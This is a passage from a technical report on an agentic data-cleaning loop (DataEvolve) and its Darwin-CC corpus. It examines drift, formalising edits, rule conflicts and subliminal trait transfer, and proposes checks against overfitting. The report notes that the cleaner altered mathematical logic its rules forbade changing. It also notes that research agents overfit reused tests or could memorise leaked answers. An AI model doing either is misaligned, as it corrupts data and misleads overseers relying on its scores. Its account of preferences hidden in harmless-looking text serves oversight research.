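DataEvolve's cleaner is gpt-oss-120b, which lost more than a quarter of its score after two edits in DELEGATE-52. But that figure can't be used to estimate the damage in Darwin-CC, because DataEvolve edits each page once and never has to reverse the edit. DELEGATE-52's tasks often require a model to reorganise a whole document, with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of irrelevant material in the prompt. Laban and colleagues found that such reorganisation was harder for models than local changes to wording, which are closer to what a cleaner does.

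GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents. In a separate test on list-like documents, it scored 91.4 after 20 edits when the documents had about 1,000 tokens, and 59.9 when they had about 10,000. Many web pages are closer to the shorter length, but academic web pages contain a lot of ordinary prose, which models damaged more than repetitive, structured text.

A simple test would give more relevant evidence. In the notation used earlier, f(d, s) is document d after cleaning with rule set s. A stable cleaner should leave its own output alone:

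f(f(d, s), s) = f(d, s).

If a second pass over 500 cleaned pages changes many of them, either the first pass missed some clutter or the cleaner is rewriting text that needs no repair. If few pages change, the first pass may still have done damage. For example, it could have deleted the doses from a page that the second pass then left unchanged.

Cleaners could also edit a page with a small program instead of copying out the whole page. Mi and colleagues cite two systems that do this, ProX and RefineX. If a program deletes lines 4 to 7, it can't accidentally change a number in line 20. It can still delete the wrong lines, but a reviewer can see exactly what it removed.

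Tools alone don't guarantee this benefit. In DELEGATE-52, four GPT models did about 6 points worse on average when they could read and write files and run code. They often still wrote out whole files themselves instead of using code to edit them. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the benchmark as a stress test and cautions that its simple tool setup doesn't represent production systems, which can check each step. It also reports that Python files lost less than 1% on average, so the damage depends heavily on the kind of document.

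Newer models would probably do better. GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, compared with 71.5 for GPT 5.4, and only 16 months separate the two versions tested. There appear to be no DELEGATE-52 results for models released since the study.

Long tasks remained difficult in two later benchmarks. *DocOps* (2026), a set of 210 document tasks, reports substantially lower performance when agents must track changes over more steps. *NetlistBench* (2026) asked models to make several dependent changes to a circuit description from a single instruction. Claude's success rate fell from 80% with three changes to 26% with 15. If each change had the same independent chance of success, 80% for three would imply 33% for 15 (0.80⁵), so compounding errors explain most of Claude's decline. The same calculation doesn't fit GPT-4.1, which fell from 71% to 34% rather than the predicted 18%.

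### Repeated paraphrase

Repeated paraphrasing can change a text without an obvious failure at any step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase their own paraphrases. The wording often settled into a cycle of two versions, so that each new paraphrase closely resembled the one two steps earlier. Changing the prompt, switching models or adding randomness didn't reliably break the cycle.

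This may be related to the smaller losses that Laban and colleagues saw when a model repeated one task. In both cases, later rounds change the text less because it has reached a form that the model tends to reproduce. This stability isn't necessarily good for a training corpus, since many differently worded pages could move towards the same few phrasings.

Facts can shift as well. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that distortions built up as text passed through chains of translations. The amount of distortion depended on the languages and the complexity of the chain, and careful prompting reduced it. This suggests that a cleaning agent strictly instructed to delete clutter and preserve the wording should cause less drift than one told only to improve the page.

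DataEvolve's single pass can't produce a long chain of paraphrases. But GAIR released Darwin-CC publicly, and another developer could run it through a different cleaner. That cleaner would receive the reworded warning about African lakes without the reason the first cleaner removed, and it couldn't recover that reason from the page alone.

### When cleaned data trains the next cleaner

The longest feedback path passes through a model's training. A developer might clean a corpus with one model, train a second model on the result, and use the second to clean data for a third. Any preference the first model leaves in the data could then influence what the second treats as normal text.

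Research on *model collapse* covers a more extreme version, in which each model trains on text from an earlier model. Suppose a phrase appears in 1 of every 1,000 human documents, and a model has learned that rate exactly. If it writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none contains the phrase (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If none does, a model trained from scratch on only those documents can't learn the phrase, so the loss carries over to later generations. Rare material tends to disappear first, and the remaining text becomes less varied.

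In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28, meaning later models predicted it less well. The decline was only minor when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each generation.

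Whether new data replaces the old data or joins it makes a large difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analysed both cases for linear regression, a simple method that fits a line or plane to data. Let c be the error from fitting the original data once. After n generations, the expected error is

c × n if each new dataset replaces the last,

and at most

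c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if each new dataset joins all the earlier ones.

When data accumulates, the newest dataset makes up only 1/n of the total, so its random errors move the fitted result by 1/n as much as they would with replacement and add 1/n² as much to the expected squared error. After ten generations, that error is 10c with replacement but at most 1.55c with accumulation, and with accumulation it stays below 1.65c however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained small language models on children's stories, although the formula doesn't apply exactly to language models. Accumulation also requires each generation to train on more data.

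Light editing is much less prone to this kind of collapse, because most of the words still come from human authors. A rare phrase stays in the data unless the cleaner deletes or rewords it, whereas in generated text it appears only if the model happens to produce it again.

Repeated deletion can still have a similar effect. If each generation removes 5% of the informal pages left by the previous one, the losses build up as in the earlier ten-round example. They don't build up if every generation starts from the raw corpus, because 95% of the informal pages remain each time.

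Errors may still build up when each round starts from raw text if the cleaner changes between rounds. A model that trained on fewer informal pages might remove 6% of them instead of 5%, and its successor might remove 7%. Storing the raw files makes this reversible, but the protection that Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe comes from training on the original data in every generation. For a cleaned corpus, that would mean training on some raw pages, including their clutter. A cleaner that never trains on the loop's output would also break the cycle, although its own biases would remain.

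Mi and colleagues tested only the first step of such a chain, since they didn't use the models they trained to clean another corpus.

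## What the cleaned data lose and gain

One cleaning pass can change how a corpus reads. Darwin-CC, the corpus DataEvolve produced, raised the average benchmark score by 3.96 points, but the rule sets and examples that Mi and colleagues published also show a shift towards formal prose and, in places, a change in how certain the text sounds.

### Rules that go against the designer's instructions

The designer's prompt includes an instruction to preserve "the authenticity of the original document as much as possible". The observer's prompt describes good training text as "diverse in style and complexity". The winning rule set for lower-quality mathematics conflicts with both, because its sixth instruction has the cleaner remove "conversational or informal register", including greetings, slang, filler words and the author's asides, and maintain "an academic, formal tone".

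The prompts may have caused this. Both describe the pages as mostly academic in style, which could make chatty passages look like a fault to the model. If the observer or the judge added informality to the issue list, the designer may have written a rule against it in response. This is a guess, because Mi and colleagues don't publish the issue lists.

Asides on a mathematics page can be worth keeping. A student who writes "I tried induction first, but the second step fails" shows how people find proofs. The rule set also requires the cleaner to keep conceptual explanations and solution steps, so the cleaner would have to decide which instruction applies to that sentence.

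The rule set for high-quality medicine contains a more direct conflict. Instruction 1 forbids the cleaner to add any qualifier that the original text lacks. Instruction 8 requires it to add one, such as "may" or "has been reported", to a complete medical claim that cites no source, or else delete the claim. Patient leaflets rarely cite sources for basic facts. Instruction 1 would leave the sentence "A normal resting heart rate is 60 to 100 beats per minute" unchanged, but instruction 8 would make it tentative or remove it.

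A cleaner can reasonably hedge an advertiser's claim that a herb cures diabetes. But if it also hedges a well-established claim, the two sound equally uncertain, and a model trained on them has one less clue for telling them apart.

Instruction 7 could add to the problem because it deletes a citation such as "(Smith et al.)" if the page has no matching reference entry. If the web crawl lost the reference list, a claim for which the author cited a source would look unsupported. Instruction 4 replaces the name of an essential institution with a neutral phrase, and its example is "multiple academic centers". A cleaner that copied this example would turn a trial at one hospital into a trial at several, which would make the evidence sound stronger.

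### Two pages before and after cleaning

Mi and colleagues print one example for each rule set. The medical one is the warning about African lakes, and the mathematical one is the forum page with two answers. This table lists the changes, apart from minor ones to spacing, punctuation and grammar:

| Page | Original | Cleaned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakes | "To avoid any risk of infection" | Deleted | The advice loses its reason |
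| Lakes | "the rule is simple" | Deleted | Less conversational |
| Lakes | "don't bathe or walk in bare feet" | "Avoid bathing or walking barefoot" | More formal and less blunt |
| Lakes | "Particularly in Africa and Asia!" | The same words, joined to the previous sentence | Less emphatic |
| Lakes | The publisher's legal notice | Deleted | Less clutter |
| Forum | "2 Answers" | Deleted | Two people's answers read as one |
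| Forum | f′ₙ(x) = 0 ⟹ the next equation | f′ₙ(x) = 0 ⟺ the next equation | A stronger logical claim |
| Forum | "Obviously" | "clearly" | Almost none |
| Forum | "and you will get" | "you obtain" | More formal |
| Forum | "last expresion is 0" | "This expression is zero" | Correct spelling, more formal |
| Forum | "This would be your Mₙ" | "this gives Mₙ" | More certain, and no longer addressed to the asker |

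The lakes page shrank from 96 words to 49. Of the 47 lost words, 35 came from the legal notice and 12 from the advice, which went from 25 words to 13. The cleaner did not hedge the page's opening claim about three main sources of the disease, although the page cites nothing to support it, so the cleaner apparently doesn't always apply instruction 8.

The new arrow on the forum page changes the mathematics. The author wrote that if the slope is zero, then a certain equation holds. The cleaned version adds the converse, that if the equation holds, the slope is zero. Here the converse is true, because

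f′ₙ(x) = n²(1 − x²)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − x² − 2nx²),

and the first part can't be zero when x lies between 0 and 1. A cleaner that made the same change elsewhere could turn a true statement into a false one. For example, x = 2 implies x² = 4, but x² = 4 doesn't imply x = 2. The rule set forbids changes to the mathematical logic, but the cleaner made one anyway.

The last change in the table is to the answer with the wrong formula. The original had a misspelling, a typed "+-" and a tentative "would be", all signs of a quick forum reply. The cleaned answer is just as wrong but looks more like a textbook. People use such signs to decide how much to trust a page, and a language model may learn to do the same.

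The medical rules can therefore make a sound claim more tentative. The mathematical cleaning made a mistaken claim sound more confident. Two examples aren't enough to tell how often either happens across 672 billion tokens.

### Where the tokens went

The losses below are new calculations from token counts that Mi and colleagues give to the nearest billion.

| Category | Raw (billions) | Cleaned (billions) | Lost |
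|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality mathematics | 7 | 5 | 29% |
| High-quality computer science | 32 | 24 | 25% |
| High-quality medicine | 52 | 29 | 44% |
| High-quality other STEM | 71 | 51 | 28% |
| **All high-quality** | **162** | **109** | **33%** |
| Lower-quality mathematics | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| Lower-quality computer science | 107 | 78 | 27% |
| Lower-quality medicine | 164 | 132 | 20% |
| Lower-quality other STEM | 233 | 179 | 23% |
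| **All lower-quality** | **510** | **395** | **23%** |
| **Total** | **672** | **504** | **25%** |

Rounding makes the two mathematics figures very rough. The loss from high-quality mathematics could be anywhere from 15% to 40%.

High-quality pages lost more than lower-quality pages, although a cleaner might be expected to do the opposite. Most of the difference comes from medicine. Excluding medicine, high-quality pages lost 27% and the rest lost 24%, and in computer science the lower-quality pages lost slightly more. Within medicine, the high-quality share of the tokens fell from 24% to 18%.

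The 44% loss may be due to the rules for high-quality medical data, which require the cleaner to delete ambiguous clauses and unsupported claims. The rules for lower-quality medical data may be more lenient, but Mi and colleagues don't print them.

The content of the pages could also explain the large loss of text. Pages full of clinical detail have more uncited figures and references to missing tables for the cleaner to delete. A page labeled high quality can contain a lot of advertising, in which case a large loss would be a good result.

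The search may also have contributed, since each category had only one 30-round run and another run might have ended with gentler rules. The judge's preference for visible edits would have the most effect on pages that needed little work. The cleaner may also have shortened useful sentences, as it did on the lakes page.

Running both medical rule sets on the same pages from both categories would help separate these explanations. If the high-quality rule set removed about 44% from either kind of page, the rules would be the main cause. If high-quality pages lost about 44% under either rule set, the pages would be the main cause.

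Token counts also don't show what the cleaner adds. The mathematics rules convert formulas to LaTeX, a standard notation for typesetting, in which the single character "½" becomes the 11 characters "\frac{1}{2}". Lower-quality mathematics text could have lost a lot of prose and gained about as many tokens of notation. Consistent notation is useful because a model no longer has to learn several ways of writing the same formula.

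### Benchmarks that fell

Mi and colleagues single out four benchmarks on which the cleaned data did worse. HellaSwag tests everyday scenes, SIQA social situations, PIQA practical tasks, and DROP arithmetic and other reasoning about a passage.

| Benchmark | Raw data | Lower-scoring rule set | Best rule sets | Change from raw to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 65.32 | 64.36 | 62.21 | −3.11 |
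| DROP | 19.57 | 19.48 | 18.49 | −1.08 |
| SIQA | 44.36 | 43.58 | 43.57 | −0.79 |
| PIQA | 76.79 | 76.80 | 76.15 | −0.64 |

They hypothesize that cleaning removed colloquial and conversational language, so the model became less familiar with the way these tests are worded. They note that the gaps appeared at the start of training and then stayed stable, which suggests a lasting difference between the datasets and not just slower learning.

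The HellaSwag results support this most strongly. The standard test has about 10,000 questions, so a fall of 3.11 points is a net loss of over 300 correct answers, too many to be explained by which questions the test happens to include. The HellaSwag score also fell about three times as much under the rule sets the judge preferred as under the one it scored lower. This would be expected if the judge rewarded formality, but with one training run per dataset it could also be chance.

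The evidence from the other three benchmarks is weaker. PIQA has about 1,800 questions, so its score fell by about a dozen answers. Scores on RACE and BBH, which Mi and colleagues class as unchanged, fell by 0.76 and 0.65 points, about as much as on SIQA and PIQA. The researchers separate the two groups by their learning curves, which crossed repeatedly on RACE and BBH. DROP also fits the hypothesis poorly because its passages come from Wikipedia, which isn't written in a colloquial style.

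The printed instruction against informal language cannot by itself explain the fall on HellaSwag either. It applied only to lower-quality mathematics, which makes up less than 1% of the raw tokens. For the loss of informal language to explain the fall, the other rule sets would have to contain similar instructions, or the cleaner would have to formalise text without being told to, as it did on the lakes page.

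Lost subject matter is another possibility. The mathematics rules delete event schedules, museum announcements and community notices. On an academic website, these passages may contain most of the text about everyday life. Removing them would make the corpus both more formal and less informative about ordinary activities, and the benchmark scores can't separate these two effects.

### Why the similarity checks stayed steady

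Mi and colleagues did check whether cleaning had changed the meaning of the text or reduced its variety. For meaning, they compared 1,500 documents before and after processing, using a similarity score on which identical texts get 1:

| Comparison with the original | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| DataEvolve's cleaning | 0.958 |
| Rewriting in the style of Wikipedia | 0.937 |
| Rewriting as questions and answers | 0.882 |
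| An unrelated document | 0.619 |

They conclude that cleaning preserves the original content, and the ranking supports this for subject matter. But the score is a poor measure of register. Wikipedia-style rewriting (second row) deliberately changes the register of a whole document and still scores 0.937, only 0.021 below cleaning. If cleaning had made every page noticeably more formal, it could easily still have scored 0.958.

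Similarity scores of this kind usually come from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for each document so that documents on similar subjects are close together. "This drug cures the infection" and "This drug may cure the infection" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings are usually close. An average over 1,500 documents also changes little when a few pages are seriously damaged, as with the judge's average rating.

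To measure variety, they calculated the average distance between the embeddings of different documents. It barely moved, from 1.376 to 1.374. But a shift that affects every document in the same way doesn't change this distance. If a and b are the embeddings of two documents and greater formality adds the same amount v to both, the difference between them is

(a + v) − (b + v) = a − b.

Real edits are less uniform than this, but the measure is still poorly suited to detecting when the whole corpus drifts in one direction.

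Their other measure of variety was Shannon entropy, which is higher when a text spreads its use over many different words. If pₓ is the share of all words that are word x, the entropy is

H = −(sum of pₓ log₂ pₓ over all words).

The formula depends on how often words occur, not on which words they are. If a cleaner replaced every "kids" with "youngsters", and "youngsters" had not appeared before, H would not change. If hedging doubled the frequency of "may" from 1 word in 1,000 to 2, H would change by about 0.0015 bits, far less than the increase from 10.84 to 10.87 that Mi and colleagues measured.

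One check showed a clear change. The overlap in two-word sequences between documents fell by 21.7%, from 0.0148 to 0.0116. Mi and colleagues attribute this to the removal of repeated boilerplate and near-duplicates. Boilerplate is the likelier reason, since the cleaner can't detect near-duplicate pages. The drop is a gain because a model learns little from thousands of copies of the same cookie notice.

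### Whose language filters remove

Filters changed the mix of language in training data long before agents wrote them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a widely used web corpus of 156 billion tokens. C4's makers had dropped every document that contained a word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep offensive words out of search suggestions.

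Dodge and colleagues labeled the documents by dialect, using a model trained on tweets. The blocklist had removed 42% of those in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It was also more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than documents that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

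These dialects were already rare before the blocklist was applied. African American English made up 0.07% of documents in the finished corpus and only about 0.11% before the blocklist, as calculated from the removal rates and the size of the corpus. C4's other filters had already run by then and may also have removed some dialect text.

Classifiers may remove good text in dialect or colloquial language, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025).

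Editing can erase dialects in a way that is harder to measure than removal by a blocklist. A blocklist removes whole documents, so researchers can count how many it removed from each dialect. If a cleaner rewrites a page from African American English into standard academic English, the dialect is lost but the document count stays the same. Mi and colleagues don't report any measurements by dialect, so it is unknown whether this happened in Darwin-CC.

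### What quality classifiers reward

Many developers now filter pages with a classifier that predicts how educational each one is, usually trained on a language model's ratings. According to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), rephrasing a page in Wikipedia's style can raise its score enough to pass the filter. An educational filter and a cleaner that makes text more formal would therefore both push a corpus toward formal prose. If a developer used the classifier to check the cleaner's work, the score could rise from the change in style alone.

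Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied what such filters select. The paper, from Apple, first appeared as *The Data-Quality Illusion*. It covers classifiers that learn to tell a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web pages. An ideal classifier of this kind ranks a document x by the ratio

r(x) = p_good(x) ÷ p_web(x),

where p_good is the document's probability in the trusted set and p_web its probability on the web. Suppose plain explanations make up 30% of the trusted set and 15% of the web, while exam-style questions make up 5% and 0.5%. The ratios are 2 and 10, so a strict filter would keep the exam questions first, although the trusted set contains six times as many plain explanations. The filter selects what sets the trusted documents apart from the web, which may not be what is typical of them.

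In these experiments, stricter filtering generally improved the scores of 350-million-parameter models on ARC-Easy, a school science test. But for two of the trusted sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages were worse at predicting the trusted text, which developers had chosen as their standard, than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the classifier measures quality in a more general sense. They reasoned that if it did, training on highly rated pages should also help a model predict lower-rated ones. This mostly held when they created bad text by shuffling the tokens in some documents, but not when they separated pages by the classifier's ratings. They conclude that those ratings are closer to a measure of style or subject.

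The study recommends using filters to remove bad data at scale instead of looking for a tiny "golden" subset. This gives some support to DataEvolve's rules against page tags and advertising, although the study selected whole documents and didn't edit them. The study offers no comparable reason to make readable text more formal.

### Preferences carried by harmless-looking text

An agent that cleans data may also leave traces that no reader would notice. In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from another model's output, although the output has no apparent connection with the trait. Cloud and colleagues published the original demonstration in 2025. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on those numbers, then chose owls as its favourite animal much more often.

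In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) ran the experiment closest to data cleaning. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and then had it paraphrase sentences about other subjects as faithfully as possible. Another model discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or lower for fidelity, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

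The new model named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a model trained on paraphrases from a neutral copy. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Training on the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases of hostile statements, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies", still produced an increase of 18.1 points.

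*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated the paraphrasing effect with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a preference for tigers. A cleaned page can therefore keep the meaning of its original, and pass a check that compares the two, while its choice of words still carries a preference.

The effect can be fragile, though. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters fixed, and not when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. Before training, one model named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training, it named them up to 50.4% of the time when the instructions matched those used in training, but at most 13.1% when the researchers left them out.

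Later work showed that the effect doesn't require LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it while training all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a small model. They also tested whether preferences pass between different models, which matters for DataEvolve because its cleaner, gpt-oss-120b, is unrelated to the models that trained on Darwin-CC. The table gives their results for number sequences. A run counts as successful if the student's preference exceeded that of every comparison model.

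| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different random starts and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Preferences can pass between unrelated models, but usually much more weakly than between related ones. Among Pythia models, the strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at language.

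Tang and colleagues then replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones in which each number appeared as often as before. These still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models. So in at least some models, a small change in how often each item appears can pass on a preference even when the order is random. A cleaner also changes word frequencies on every page it rewords.

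A loop that only selects documents doesn't fully avoid the problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that gives a model a trait and then picks the existing examples that best match that model's preferences. Training on those examples can pass the trait on, even though the model wrote none of them. Here, though, the researchers choose the trait and select for it deliberately.

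Nothing published suggests that Darwin-CC carries a hidden preference of this kind. Its cleaner was not told to favour anything except clean academic text, and the paraphrase experiments involved fine-tuning models that were already trained, whereas Mi and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. The cleaner is more likely to pass on formality, because at least one of its rule sets required it and both published examples show it.

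## Checks that catch overfitting and drift

Darwin-CC became more formal without anyone deciding that it should, and the similarity checks that Mi and colleagues ran could hardly have revealed the change. Counting informal pages before and after cleaning might have revealed it. Most of the failures described so far have a check that takes similarly little effort, but researchers have tested only some of these checks, mostly outside data curation.

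| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring finalists on new pages | A winner chosen partly by luck | Statistical theory |
| One test for a single final use | Fitting a reused test | Experiments with agents |
| Repeated training runs | Luck in training | Routine in small experiments |
| The Ladder and Thresholdout | Fitting a test through its feedback | Proofs and simulations |
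| Frozen judge and calibration set | A moving standard | Proposal |
| Untouched originals and edit logs | Damage that nobody can trace or undo | In use, benefit unmeasured |
| Loss counts by subgroup | Drift in what the corpus contains | Found bias in an existing corpus |
| Control documents | Missed faults and needless edits | Studies of tables |
| A random share of the data | Rules that squeeze out whole kinds of text | Found by search, never tested separately |

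### Rescoring, final tests and repeated runs

In the earlier example of 30 rule sets whose true quality had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the winner's true lead over the average was 0.28 points, while the best rule set led by 0.41. If the judge rated each of the top five again on 500 new pages, the winner's true lead would rise to about 0.36 points, according to a new calculation with the same assumptions. Its score would overstate that lead by about 0.03 points instead of 0.32. The 2,500 extra ratings are more than the 1,500 that DataEvolve collects for a category in 30 rounds, but they take far less compute than training a model.

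The judge should rate all the finalists on the same pages. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that research agents often failed to pick their best attempt, particularly when the attempts shared little information. It suggests, but didn't test, that this happened because the agents designed a separate validation split for each independent attempt, so the scores weren't comparable. DataEvolve's scores are similarly hard to compare because every round uses different pages.

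If the loop has to reuse a fixed set of questions, new pages don't help, and it needs another test that the agents never see. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from only 32 of them. It developed its methods on results from six models and tested each method by predicting one of the six from the other five. Over 34 attempts, the prediction error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the researchers had hidden from the agent, the error went from 3.90 to 4.00. One hidden model is a small test, but without it the final method would have looked almost perfect.

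A final test works only once. If an operator rejects a rule set because of its test result and has the agents continue working, the next rule set needs a new test.

When the score comes from a trained model, the operator should also repeat the training. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.71 points. Three runs per dataset reduce it to 0.41. Each run should use a new draw of documents as well as a new seed. *AutoData* trains four copies for each program on the same draw, so the differences among them don't include variation from document sampling. Three runs triple the training compute, so repeating the training makes most sense for finalists.

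### Limiting what a test reveals

The simplest way to limit feedback is to remove the answers from it. The first experiment in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) used data from Quran recitations. Its report on failed cases included the expected answers, so an agent could memorise them. For the second experiment, the researchers removed the answers and fixed a split with 151 examples for the agents and 107 hidden examples for the final test. They told the agents that the hidden examples existed, and scored the final programs themselves. These changes need almost no compute, but they give the agents less to learn from.

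#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a stricter method for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. The software reports a new score only when it clearly beats the best so far:

1. Set the best error so far, R, to infinity and choose a step size η.
2. Measure the new submission's error on the hidden test.
3. If that error is below R − η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and make it the new R.
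4. Report R, whether or not it has changed.

Here is a short run with a step of one percentage point:

| Submission | Measured error | Error it must beat | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | None | 41% |
| 2 | 40.7% | 40% | 41% |
| 3 | 39.4% | 40% | 39% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 38% | 39% |
| 5 | 39.7% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 | 37.3% | 38% | 37% |

Submission 4 did better than submission 3 and submission 5 did worse, but the agent gets the same answer for both. It therefore can't build on small differences that may be luck, but it also misses small improvements that are real.

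Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It compares the new submission with the best one so far, question by question, and requires a lead of more than one standard error. On 1,000 questions, the required lead is about 1 point if the two models disagree on 100 questions and about 2 points if they disagree on 400. Blum and Hardt call this test mainly heuristic because it doesn't correct for the number of attempts.

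They tested this version by simulating an attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers. The attack submits random guesses and combines those that score well, like the 200 guessing models described earlier. An ordinary leaderboard soon showed a large false improvement, while the Ladder's error stayed small. By a new calculation, the Ladder would usually reveal only two or three different scores for the 200 guesses in the earlier 1,000-question example.

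Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition to see how much the Ladder disadvantages honest entrants. A few of the top ten changed places, but the differences were not statistically significant. The replay shows that the Ladder did little harm in that competition, but it doesn't show that the Ladder helped, because little overfitting had occurred there.

Agents that work in parallel should share one Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Ten agents with a Ladder each could therefore need ten times as much test data.

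#### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that uses an open dataset that the agent can study freely and a hidden one that only the software can read. It works with any score between 0 and 1 that the software can average over examples.

1. Choose a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. Add random noise to T.
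2. For each query, calculate the average score on both datasets.
3. If the two averages differ by less than the noisy threshold plus another random amount, report the open average.
4. Otherwise report the hidden average with noise added, reduce B by one and draw new noise for T.
5. Stop answering when B reaches zero.

Suppose T is 0.04 and the noise is small. If a rule set scores 0.82 on the open pages and 0.80 on the hidden ones, the agent gets the answer 0.82 and learns only that the two scores are close. If the scores are 0.88 and 0.79, the agent gets roughly 0.79 and uses up one unit of its budget. The noise makes it hard for the agent to learn about any single hidden page.

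The researchers tested Thresholdout on artificial data where no classifier could do better than guessing. KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015) reports the results, averaged over 100 runs and compared with accuracy on 10,000 new examples. Thresholdout's estimate stayed close to the correct 50%.

Its formal guarantee requires a great deal of data. Suppose a loop tests 30 rule sets and wants scores within 0.1 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. These are new calculations from the published formulas:

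| Method | Documents needed |
|---|---|
| New documents for every rule set | 355 each, about 10,600 in total |
| The Ladder, for the best score only | About 35,000 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of five | About 6 million |

The last two figures are worst-case guarantees, and both methods can work with much less data in practice. Still, a web corpus has hundreds of millions of pages, and a judge can rate any of them without an answer key, so a loop like DataEvolve should draw new pages instead. The Ladder and Thresholdout are more useful when test material is scarce, as with benchmark questions or human-rated pages.

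Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers only pass or fail and stops after a set number of failures. With 30 queries and at most three failures, an agent can receive only 4,526 different sequences of answers, compared with about a billion without the limit. By the bound given earlier for reused tests, the limit narrows the margin of error on 1,000 examples from about 11 points to 8.

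### A judge that stays the same

The operator can keep the judge's standard from shifting between rounds by freezing the judge's model, prompt and issue list, and by hiding the round number from it. The designer can still use the growing issue list. A hosted model may change or disappear, so a model with downloadable parameters is a safer judge.

Shankar and colleagues found that people often discover what they want only after seeing results, so a frozen standard can also be a bad one. If the loop reveals an important new fault, the operator can issue a new version of the standard. The judge must then re-rate the leading rule sets, because scores from different versions are not comparable.

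A *calibration set* shows whether the freeze has worked. It might contain 200 pairs of original and cleaned pages that people have already rated, including some damaged ones. The judge rates the same pairs every few rounds. If its rating of a single pair varies by about 1 point from one run to the next, the change in the average over all 200 pairs has a standard error of 0.07, so a shift of 0.2 points would be detectable.

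The human ratings also show which kinds of damage the judge misses. However, a judge that agrees with people may still fail to predict what a model will learn, since the human experts in Shin and Kim's study preferred a corpus that gave no better answers. Mi and colleagues report no calibration against human ratings, and its benefit for curation loops is untested.

### Originals, edit logs and subgroup counts

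In its vision-language run, Hugging Face left the 4.65 terabytes of original data files unchanged. The software removed unwanted samples from a 2.7-gigabyte index, and training could use only the samples listed there. Putting a sample's entry back in the index restored it.

The software also recorded what it removed. According to one report, it checked 583,277 pictures and removed 19,268 samples because they resembled benchmark images. When it converted outside datasets, it counted how many samples it rejected for each reason. These records make it possible to trace mistakes, but Hugging Face didn't measure how many mistakes they prevented. However, the list of frozen files left out the image-annotation script, and the agent rewrote that script to add a feature.

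A loop that edits text needs a more detailed log. Software can compare each page before and after cleaning and record every changed passage, along with the version of the rule set in use. A language model can then identify the instruction that permits each change, and a person should review any change that no instruction permits. This process would have flagged the reworded advice on the African lakes page. The model may match some edits to the wrong instruction, but those edits will still be in the log.

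Keeping the originals is cheap. At four bytes per token, DataEvolve's raw corpus would take up about 2.7 terabytes.

#### Counting what disappears

Liang and colleagues recommend reporting what share of the data a pipeline keeps, how the data are distributed across subjects, and what people find when they inspect samples. They present this as part of a proposed system and don't test it. But counts by subgroup can work. Dodge and colleagues used them to show that C4's blocklist removed text in some dialects more often than in others. C4's developers could have made the same counts before they released the corpus.

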